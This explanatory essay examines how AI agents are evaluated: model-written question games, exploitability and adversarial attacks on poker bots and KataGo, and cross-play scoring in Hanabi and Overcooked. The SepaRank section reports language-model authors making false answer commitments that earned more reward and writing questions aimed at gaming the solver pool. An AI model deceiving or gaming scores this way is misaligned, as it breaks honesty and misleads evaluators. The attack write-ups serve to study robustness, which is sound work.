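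Suppose the author asks, "Am I thinking of an even number?" No solver can know, so every solver's best answer is 0.5. The variance is then zero, so the author earns nothing. The same happens with a factoring question that is too hard for all the solvers.

This protection depends on solvers reporting their uncertainty. If three solvers confidently guess 0.9 and the other two 0.1, the author earns 0.61, more than for the genuine question above. GPT-4o-mini showed similar overconfidence in the trial of SepaRank. Its answers were confident but on the wrong side 40% of the time, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

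The models writing the questions also found some whose answer depends on the reader. The models played under false names, and one question asked whether "your player name" was on a list of five. Solvers who answered for themselves would disagree with each other, but the question's author had committed to one answer for everyone. GPT-5.5 worked out from earlier rounds that the author, who played as Judy, committed to the answer that was true for Judy.

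### The trial of SepaRank

The trial involved 11 models from five providers. In one version, the models wrote short programs that returned 0 or 1, and in the other they wrote ordinary questions. Each version had ten games of 20 rounds. In every round, each model wrote one question for five of the others. To save money, the researchers set the models' reasoning to its minimum. A model's score for a round was the average of its results as author and solver, both converted to a common scale.

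GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. *How to Measure Intelligence Beyond Human Scale?*, a post presenting the results, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the scores and an average of ordinary benchmarks. For individual benchmarks, the correlation was 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.84 with the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 0.70 with the AIME mathematics competition and 0.61 with GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics.

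These are high figures, but with only 11 models, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. The models also ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, two models that almost any reasonable test would rank correctly. In *LivingArena*, where the models were closer in ability, the correlation with MMLU-Pro was only 0.31.

Agreement with human-written tests also can't show that SepaRank works beyond human level. It shows only that the method meets a necessary condition, giving sensible results where we already have other evidence.

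### When false answers pay

Solvers in SepaRank have to predict the author's committed answer, even if it is false. One author asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Because this author was unpredictable, Qwen 3.7 Max answered 0.5 to limit its losses. In another game, Kimi K2.7 noticed that whenever an author asked if it was a particular year, the committed answer was "yes", so it predicted "yes".

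In the program version, 87% of authors' commitments matched what their program actually returned. The false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as the honest ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out what the program would return while others expected a lie. GPT-5.5 had the highest score and was the least honest, making false commitments 41% of the time according to the newsletter summary.

Part of the 2.4 may reflect which authors lied. If better authors lie more often, false commitments will earn more on average even if lying itself doesn't help. But the rules do give authors a reason to be unpredictable, and they can penalise clear and honest writing. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and put comments in 92% of its programs. It came fifth in this version despite ranking third as a solver.

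For programs, an easy remedy is to score solvers against what the program actually returns. Doing the same for open-ended questions would require a judge, which SepaRank was designed to avoid.

### How much the result depends on the pool

An author's reward also depends on which models answer. A question that separates weak models from strong ones could receive a reward of 0.96 with a panel of two weak and three strong solvers, but at most 0.64 if only one of the five is weak, and 0 if none are. Authors can therefore do well by repeatedly writing questions that only the weakest models fail, which does little to rank the strongest ones.

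To counter this, Han and colleagues select high-scoring models as solvers more often as the game goes on. This directs effort to the top of the ranking but changes the reference population during the test. Each round's score is also relative to the other contestants.

The ranking of puzzle authors may depend less on the pool than their rewards do. Henniger and Poesia gave the puzzles from their duels to three fixed solvers. Ranking the puzzle authors by how often these solvers failed their puzzles gave almost the same order as the duels, with a correlation of 0.99.

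Pratt and colleagues fix the pool of solvers from the start. In *Ask-E*, an author model puts four trial questions to a pair of solvers and then writes a final question, which succeeds if exactly one solver gets it right. Every author faces the same 190 pairs, drawn from 20 models, so results from different dates are comparable. The best author, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 44.9% of the time.

However, the score doesn't depend on which of the two solvers succeeds. If each independently has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, exactly one will succeed half the time. An author that could reliably write such questions would score 50%, beating Gemini without distinguishing between the solvers' abilities.

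## How strong is an agent against the opponent that suits it worst?

An average result can hide a weakness that only one opponent would exploit, however carefully the evaluator chooses the opponents. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who moves at random, it breaks even on average, as a perfect player would. Against one who always plays paper, it loses half the rounds, draws a quarter and wins a quarter, for an average score of −0.25 per round.

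| Opponent | 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | Perfect play (a third each) | Always rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 | 0 | +1 |

Over these four opponents, all three agents average exactly 0, so the average tells us nothing about their robustness.

### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the policy that scores highest against given, fixed policies of the other agents. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for two-player zero-sum games. If v(π, π′) is the average payoff of policy π against policy π′, the best response to π is the π′ that makes this payoff as small as possible:

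b(π) = argmin over π′ of v(π, π′)

The value of the game, v*, is the average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee. The exploitability of π is how far it falls below that value against its best response:

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

In rock–paper–scissors, v* is 0. The best response to the 50–25–25 agent is to play paper every time, which gives the agent an average payoff of −0.25, so the agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Exploitability is 0 for perfect play and 1 for always playing rock.

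When the two seats of a game are unequal, evaluators find a best response to the agent in each seat and add the two shortfalls. They don't need to know v*, because the values of the two seats cancel in the sum. Suppose the first seat is worth +0.1 and the second −0.1, and an agent loses 0.2 in the first seat and 0.3 in the second against the best responses. The shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.2, and their sum of 0.5 is the total that the two best responses win. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports this sum, while *StratFormer* (2026) reports half of it, so published figures for the same agent can differ by a factor of two.

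An agent with low exploitability can still win much less than possible against a weak opponent. Timbers and colleagues played a nearly perfect program for Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, against a poor one. The nearly perfect program won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. However, a best response can be very exploitable itself. For example, the player who always chooses paper beats the 50–25–25 agent but loses every round to an opponent who always chooses scissors.

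*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the traditional definition of exploitability covers only two-player zero-sum games. Li and colleagues use a more general formula, the average amount each player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. With three or more players, a score of zero doesn't make an agent safe, because two opponents could change their policies together.

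### Exact values in small games

Once the agent's policy is frozen, finding the opponent's best response is a single-player problem. In a game without hidden information, a program can work backwards from the final positions. It picks the best move wherever the opponent has a choice, and averages over the frozen agent's moves elsewhere.

Hidden cards complicate this, because the opponent must choose the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart. The program therefore weights each of those situations by its probability given how the frozen agent plays, and picks the action that is best on average. *NashDreamer* does this over the whole game tree and includes every possible chance event, so sampling adds no error. Li and colleagues compute exact values with linear programming instead.

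In Leduc poker, calculating exactly how an agent does against its worst opponent takes 30 microseconds, according to Timbers and colleagues. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10^14 decision points, which makes an exact answer barely feasible. The no-limit version has about 10^160 and Go has about 10^170, so evaluators have to estimate the answer for these games.

### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

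Evaluators usually estimate this by training a new program to beat the agent. The agent stays frozen while the new program learns by playing it many times. The evaluator then measures how much the new program wins in fresh games. In the version by Timbers and colleagues, the new program also searches ahead, using the frozen agent's policy to predict its replies.

They checked the method on cases with known answers. In Leduc poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, trained neural networks reached 86% to 97% of the exact value. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, training recovered 99% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random, but only 69% for one that always calls. The method was also slow, taking 150 seconds for the Leduc estimate, about five million times as long as the exact calculation.

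Apart from luck in the games played, such an estimate can be too low but not too high. Exploitability is the agent's loss against the most damaging of all possible opponents, and the trained program is just one of them. If the program wins 0.2 per round, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.2. If it wins nothing, the agent may have no weakness, or the training may have been too short or badly designed.

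Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem in chess. Their method trained an opponent that could beat an early version of a chess agent, but it failed once the agent had trained for twice as long. They think the opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still far from perfect, since even at the end of its training it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

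The same doubt applies to *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which reports on Solly, a program for the bidding game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against an early version of Solly won about 1.0 per round, and won less against later versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the decline could also mean that the later versions' weaknesses were harder to find with the same amount of training.

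### No-limit poker

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. These programs compute a strategy for a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes, then apply that strategy to the full game.

Lisý and Bowling used a simple attacker that needs no training. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the opposing program might hold, and updates them after every action using the program's own policy. It picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again. This is often a poor assumption, but the attacker plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

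The table shows how much each program lost per hand, in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). A player who folds every hand loses 0.75.

| Program | Four actions, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slumbot (2016) | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Act1 (2016) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 3.9 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Program that tells all hands apart | −0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

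In the first column, the attacker could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. Where it attacked only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three. But both lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to the attacker at its best, over four times as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost less to the attacker. A tournament would not have revealed how heavily the two agents could lose or which of them would lose less.

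The results also depended heavily on the attacker's settings. Slumbot lost 0.8 when the attacker bet in all four rounds and 3.8 when the attacker bet only in the last two. The attacker is greedy, and its early bets make Slumbot fold hands that would have won the attacker more money later.

A weak attacker can make a program look safer than it is, as the last program in the table shows. This program tells all hands apart but considers only the four actions. It won 0.5 big blinds per hand against Lisý and Bowling's simple attacker when that attacker was limited to the same four. Lisý and Bowling calculated that the best possible response within those actions would have won 0.09 big blinds per hand from the program. When the simple attacker could use more bet sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

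### Beating KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it. These opponents could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. So that the opponents would win some games, the researchers first trained them against early, weak versions of KataGo, moving to a stronger version each time the opponents won often enough.

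The first attack took 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

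Repeating the training against the protected version of KataGo produced a different attack. The new opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The opponent won 97% of games against the original KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

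Training the adversary took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. About halfway through training, it was already winning 94% of its games against the protected KataGo.

The trained opponent beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is poor at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. It predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's, so these results may slightly understate its strength.

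Czarnecki and colleagues found few such cycles near the best play, but their agents were mostly standard search programs, which had not trained to beat one particular agent. Ordinary opponents have not done so either, so a rating based on them does not reflect an agent's weakness against an opponent trained to beat it.

People can copy the attack. Another of the researchers, an expert player, studied the recorded games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually anyone.

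More recent ordinary play shows how unusual that is. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. But Shin received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The versions and settings differ, but the gap between receiving two stones and giving nine is very large.

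### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of games against the same version, even though KataGo was using far more search.

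Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table gives the trained opponents' win rates at two levels of search by the defender, and their training compute as a share of the defender's.

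| Defender | Win rate at 4,096 steps | Win rate at 65,536 steps | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first row differs from the earlier 14% because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The 467% is weak evidence that the defence worked, because the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days and its attacker, which started from the existing one, needed about 400 additional processor-days.

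Most of the successful attacks were variations of the ring. People find these variations similar and easy to stop, but a defender that had learned to handle one often lost to the next. One attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo was quite different. It made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of games at 512 steps.

The defences gave some protection. A new attacker, trained against the nine-round defender with 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The defences also weakened the program in ordinary play. The nine-round defender lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it started from, so a reader who saw only the ordinary results would have thought it the worse program.

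In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and cut an attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. According to Tseng and colleagues, the test used a set of ring positions from the earlier attack, so the improvement may not hold for an attacker trained against the new network.

Go programs may still have this weakness. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026) reports former champion Ke Jie's claim that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool. He made the claim on a livestream, without game records or win rates, and may have been describing the 2022 attack.

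### What a security test should report

Security testers often run a fixed list of attacks against an AI system and report how many succeed. The list is a fixed opponent, so the result applies only to those attacks. If KataGo's developers had tested the May 2023 version only with the original attacker, they would have concluded that the ring attack no longer worked. Defences generally do much worse against attackers who can adapt to them than against attacks prepared in advance.

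A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker. The poker and Go results show how much four conditions can matter:

| Condition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Poker attacker bets in all rounds, or waits for the last two | Slumbot loses 0.8 or 3.8 big blinds per hand |
| Access | Go attacker plays the KataGo it trained against, or an unfamiliar program, Leela Zero | Wins 97% or 6% |
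| Budget | Go attacker trains with 4.7% or 7.6% of KataGo's computing | Wins 65% or 94% |
| Chance to adapt | Go attacker plays the May 2023 KataGo before or after retraining | Wins 0 of 50 games, or 47% |

The access comparison involves two different defenders, so part of that gap may come from Leela Zero itself. Access also includes how many attempts the attacker gets. The ring attacker trained on about a million games, which would be impossible against an online service that blocked suspicious users after a hundred tries. However, once the program had found the attack, the human expert could use it without such training.

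The report should also describe the defender's conditions. KataGo's results changed with the amount of search, and it stayed frozen in all these experiments while the attacker learned. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead keep learning while someone tries to exploit it, so a test of a frozen system may overstate the danger to a service whose operators notice attacks and respond quickly.

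### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Real opponents have limited time, money and knowledge, so a worst-case score may describe an opponent the agent will never face. KataGo came out in 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had used these weaknesses before their work.

Worst-case scores can also rate a weak agent as well as or better than a strong one. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. In the poker results, folding every hand scores better than Slumbot, although Slumbot would easily beat a player who always folds.

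Their answer is to measure how hard the agent is to exploit. Tseng and colleagues turn this into a definition, which limits the opponent to no more computing per move than the agent. In simplified form, for a chosen win rate w, it is

cost(π, w) = the least training computing with which some opponent can win a share w of its games against π

An attacker now needs practically no resources against the program that always resigns, but may need a great deal against the strong chess program. For w = 50%, the attacker needs no more than it took to train the agent, because an agent breaks even against its own copy. If the attacker can copy the agent, it needs no resources, which is another reason to state the attacker's access.

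Limiting the opponent's resources seems the right reply to the objection, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Somebody may find a way to train an attacker with fewer resources, so the measured amount is only an upper limit on what an attack needs. As with estimates of exploitability, the error makes the agent look safer than it is. The resources needed can also fall sharply once an attack is public. The first ring attack took thousands of processor-days, but an expert could then learn it from game records.

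Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. An agent is "human-robust" if there is never a point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of the defended Go programs met this standard, because an amateur could have stopped the attacks almost every time. The test helps find failures that people would not expect from a strong system, but it cannot detect weaknesses that people share.

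An evaluator who knows something about the likely opponents can combine average and worst-case results. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a method from 2007 for choosing a policy, in which the opponent follows a known policy with probability p and otherwise plays as it likes. Applied to scoring, this gives

score = p × (result against the known opponent) + (1 − p) × (result against the best response)

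In the club where 80% of members always play rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors, an agent that always plays paper scores an average of 0.7 per round. Its worst result is −1, against scissors. Perfect play averages 0 against everybody, so paper is the better choice as long as at least 59% of opponents are ordinary members, even if the rest all play scissors. The evaluator has to estimate that share, and publishing a score can change it, because people who learn that an agent always plays paper will start to play scissors.

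## How can one agent be scored when success depends on its partner?

To test an agent's robustness, researchers search for the opponent it does worst against. In cooperative tasks, however, they long paired each agent with a copy of itself, which is usually about the easiest partner it could have.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to explain why this is misleading. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the remaining one. If they choose different levers, they score nothing.

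A program that practises with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. A second program trained the same way may settle on the seventh. Two programs trained separately like this pick the same lever one time in nine, so such pairs score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that agents can single out without having trained together, and two agents that both recognise this score 0.9.

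Always pulling the fourth lever is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if the partner makes it too. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem in theory, because a perfect policy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does.

### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's self-play score is its average result with copies of itself, and its cross-play score is its average result with separately made agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual calculation for two players. The evaluator trains S agents and fills in an S × S table, with one row for each agent in the first seat and one column for each agent in the second. Then

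self-play = sum of the diagonal entries / S

cross-play = sum of all other entries / (S × (S − 1))

Suppose three agents play the lever game, and two always pull the fourth lever while one always pulls the seventh. Their self-play score is 1. Of the six entries that pair different agents, two are 1 and four are 0, so their cross-play score is 0.33. The gap between the scores shows how much the agents rely on conventions that others may not share.

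Researchers study two versions of the problem. In zero-shot coordination, the agents have had no practice together, and their designers have at most agreed on a training method. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates of any kind, including people and programs trained by other methods. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) allows the agent a few games to get to know its teammates.

To test zero-shot coordination, researchers usually run one training program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. This takes much less work than having several teams write the program independently. Wolski and colleagues checked this shortcut in Yokai, a cooperative card game of memory and hints. They made 22 versions of a training program and dropped the 11 whose agents played badly even with their own copies. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89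 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The shortcut seems fair in this case, although one team made all the versions and tested only one method in one game.

### The gap in Hanabi and Overcooked

In the card game Hanabi, players build five coloured stacks of cards for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves (self-play) and 2.52 when paired with each other (cross-play). One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

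Their remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the colours differently for each player during training, so that no agreement can depend on a particular colour. The cross-play score rose to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at 23.93. When the agents also had to predict which cards were playable, the cross-play score reached 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, evidently because they shared conventions that people did not. A good cross-play score within one training method is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with other partners.

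Agents that score higher in self-play can cooperate less well with other partners. In the three-player results of *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's own method trains agents to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. Agents trained with the simplest form of this method scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play.

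*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that changing one setting in a standard training method could close most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The setting is the size of a bonus that agents get for keeping their choices random, which discourages them from fixing on an arbitrary convention early. With a weak bonus, four-player teams scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they scored 24.34 and 24.10. In Yokai, however, a bonus strong enough to close the gap also stopped the agents from learning to play well.

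Overcooked, a kitchen game, shows the same pattern. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with a program that imitated people. The difference was smaller with real people. On one layout in Overcooked V2, a harder version released in 2025, agents trained by self-play scored 172 with copies of themselves and 36 with agents from other training runs. On another layout, where the cooks must establish a convention during the game, the scores were 145 and −81.

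### The best results of 2025 and 2026

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as ordinary computer code. Each model had up to two hours to write and revise a program that would do well with independently written partners, but it could test the program only with copies of that program. Each model did this six times, starting afresh each time with differently worded instructions. The language models did not play the games.

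On the two Overcooked V2 layouts just mentioned, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 200 and 174 in self-play and 196 and 172 in cross-play. Programs by different models also worked well together. The models have learned from much of the same text, which may lead them to the same solutions, but this would help only with partners who tend to choose those solutions too. The models probably did not just remember solutions to the test, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and still beat every earlier method.

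When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models achieved higher self-play scores and larger gaps. The same model can therefore produce a good or a poor partner for strangers, depending on its instructions.

For two-player Hanabi, they used two kinds of outside partner. The first is a set of imitation bots that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained on records of human games in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. The second is a convention bot, a program that Hanabi enthusiasts wrote to follow a published set of players' conventions.

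| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With imitation bots | With convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, weak randomness bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Standard training, strong randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's code | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's code, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
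| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The strong bonus gives the best cross-play score between runs but the worst result with the imitation bots. Cross-play between runs is a useful minimum requirement, since agents that can't work with partners from other runs of the same method will probably fail with unfamiliar partners too. It does not show which agent would work best with people.

The hybrid is a neural network that trains with copies of itself while a penalty pulls its moves towards those of GPT-6 Astra's program, which follows the players' conventions. It did best with both kinds of bot, but its designers had given it the conventions, so its task was easier than that of agents without them.

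### Dividing by what the partner allows

Even a perfect agent scores low with a partner that keeps making serious mistakes. To correct for this, an evaluator can divide the agent's score with each partner by the best score any known agent achieves with that partner.

In an invented example, a novice partner allows at most 10 points and an expert 40.

| | With novice (best 10) | With expert (best 40) | Raw mean | Normalised mean |
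|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 20 | 14.5 | (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70 |
| Agent B | 4 | 32 | 18 | (0.40 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.60 |

B has the higher raw mean, and A has the higher normalised mean. The raw mean shows which agent will earn more points if half its partners are novices and half are experts, so a restaurant that only wants to sell soup should choose B. The normalised mean shows which agent comes closer, on average, to what is possible with each partner. It suits an evaluator who wants to know how well an agent adapts, or who thinks a novice's success matters as much as an expert's.

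Normalising the scores also means choosing weights. A point earned with the novice adds 1/10 to the sum and one earned with the expert adds 1/40, so a point with the novice counts four times as much. Which agent leads still depends on the mix of partners. Agent A leads on the normalised mean when more than 37.5% of partners are novices, and on the raw mean when more than about 71% are.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperative agents, use a metric of this kind called Best Response Proximity:

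proximity = score with the partner / score of the partner's best response with that partner

In a cooperative task, the best response is the policy that helps the partner most. Wang and colleagues estimate the best response's score by training an agent for each partner. If the trained agent falls short of the best response, the denominator in the tested agents' scores is too small, and they all look better than they are.

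Switching to a better reference agent raises the denominator, which can also change the ranking. If somebody finds an agent that scores 20 with the novice, A's normalised mean falls to 0.475 and B's to 0.50, which puts B ahead although neither agent has changed. Researchers who publish normalised scores should therefore state which reference agents they used.

The partner's own self-play score is a poor substitute. In Hanabi, the convention bot averages 21.05 with a copy of itself and 21.97 with the hybrid, so dividing by the self-play score would give the hybrid more than 100%. Ratios also need a meaningful zero, so they make little sense in a game with negative scores, such as Overcooked V2, unless the evaluator first subtracts a suitable baseline.

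Wang and colleagues combine the ratios by averaging the middle half and ignoring the highest and lowest quarters. This makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide complete failure with up to a quarter of the partners. They also recommend publishing the range of the middle half, but this can hide the same failures.

Their normalised scores showed that the methods they tested fell further short of the best possible result with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw scores would tend to hide this, because experts allow higher scores, so an agent can earn more points with them while falling further short of what is possible.

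### Choosing and varying the partners

Normalised scores still depend on which partners are in the test, and including many similar partners can distort them, just as copies of an opponent distort a rating.

Partners can vary in taste as well as skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. Onion soup is the efficient choice in one kitchen, so agents trained only for points all make it. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup, and an agent that has only played with partners who make onion soup will spoil it. Testing the agent only with efficient partners would not reveal this failure.

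*ZSC-Eval* produces such variety on purpose. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Draw up many reward rules that add a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a tomato, to the ordinary score.
2. For each rule, train a partner that follows it together with a teammate that cares only about the ordinary score. The teammate serves as the approximate best response.
3. Select the partners whose best responses differ most from one another.
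4. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

The third step compares the best responses because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. If one cook fetches plates from the left and another from the right, an agent may be able to treat them alike.

Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people. The rank correlations were 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in another, compared with 0.70 and 0.10 when the test partners were ordinary self-play agents. These figures are encouraging but rough, because swapping two adjacent methods in a list of five lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90.

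Dizdarević and colleagues built their partners from human behaviour instead. They trained programs on 147,621 Hanabi games from an online community to predict the players' moves. Partners trained only by imitation were brittle, making so many mistakes that they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with copies of themselves. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the human style, cut this to 0.1% or less. The final two-player bots still predicted 63% of people's moves correctly.

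Researchers can reach these bots only through a website, and each registered entry gets 1,000 games. These limits stop developers from training an agent on the partners that will test it. On the first two-player leaderboard, Off-Belief Learning scored 21.04 and an agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 10.16. The recorded players all belonged to a community with shared conventions, so a good score is weaker evidence of how well an agent would play with a family at home. Dizdarević and colleagues also left testing the bots in games with people to later work.

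### Tests with people

People learn during a test, so an agent they meet last has an advantage over one they meet first. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played Overcooked with six kinds of agent in random order. A 40-person study in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) also randomised the order, and drew each agent from one of five training runs so that one lucky run could not decide the result. Hu and colleagues had two people play the same shuffled Hanabi deck, each with a different agent, because some decks are much harder than others.

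Tests with human partners also need a reference score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used the average score people reached in Overcooked with an expert human partner, which was 3.25. In a study with 25 people, one of four agents scored higher (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence of better-than-human teamwork, because with four agents, chance alone would produce such a result roughly one time in six.

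When an agent is scored with human partners, the score also reflects how well the people adapt to the agent. If an agent always takes the left side of the kitchen, a person may quickly learn to take the right, and the team then does well even though the agent hasn't adapted. An evaluator could separate the agent's adaptation from the person's by also pairing the agent with a program that can't adapt.

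### Dividing credit within a team

With larger teams, evaluators may want to know how much each member contributed to a shared result. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, assumes that the members' skills add up:

P(team 1 wins) = Φ((sum of team 1's skills − sum of team 2's skills) / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a lead into a probability, and s reflects luck and uncertainty about the skills. After a win, the system raises the estimated skill of everyone in the winning team. Like Glicko, it changes uncertain estimates more.

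A rating system that adds up teammates' skills can separate them only if they also play in other teams. If A and B always play together, raising A's skill by 100 and lowering B's by 100 changes none of the predictions. In Game Arena's team games, teammates are copies of one model, so the results can't show how good a partner that model would be for any other agent.

Adding agents' individual skill scores also fails to predict a pair's score when success depends on shared conventions. Suppose P and Q share one convention, and R and S share another. Pairs that share a convention score 20, and the four mixed pairs score 5. Each agent therefore scores 20 with one partner and 5 with the other two, so the best additive fit gives every agent 5 points. It predicts 10 points for every pair, which is too low for the pairs that share a convention and too high for the mixed pairs.

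The Shapley value, from game theory, does not require this assumption. It uses the score of every possible subgroup. If the members join one at a time, each receives credit equal to the resulting change in the score. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

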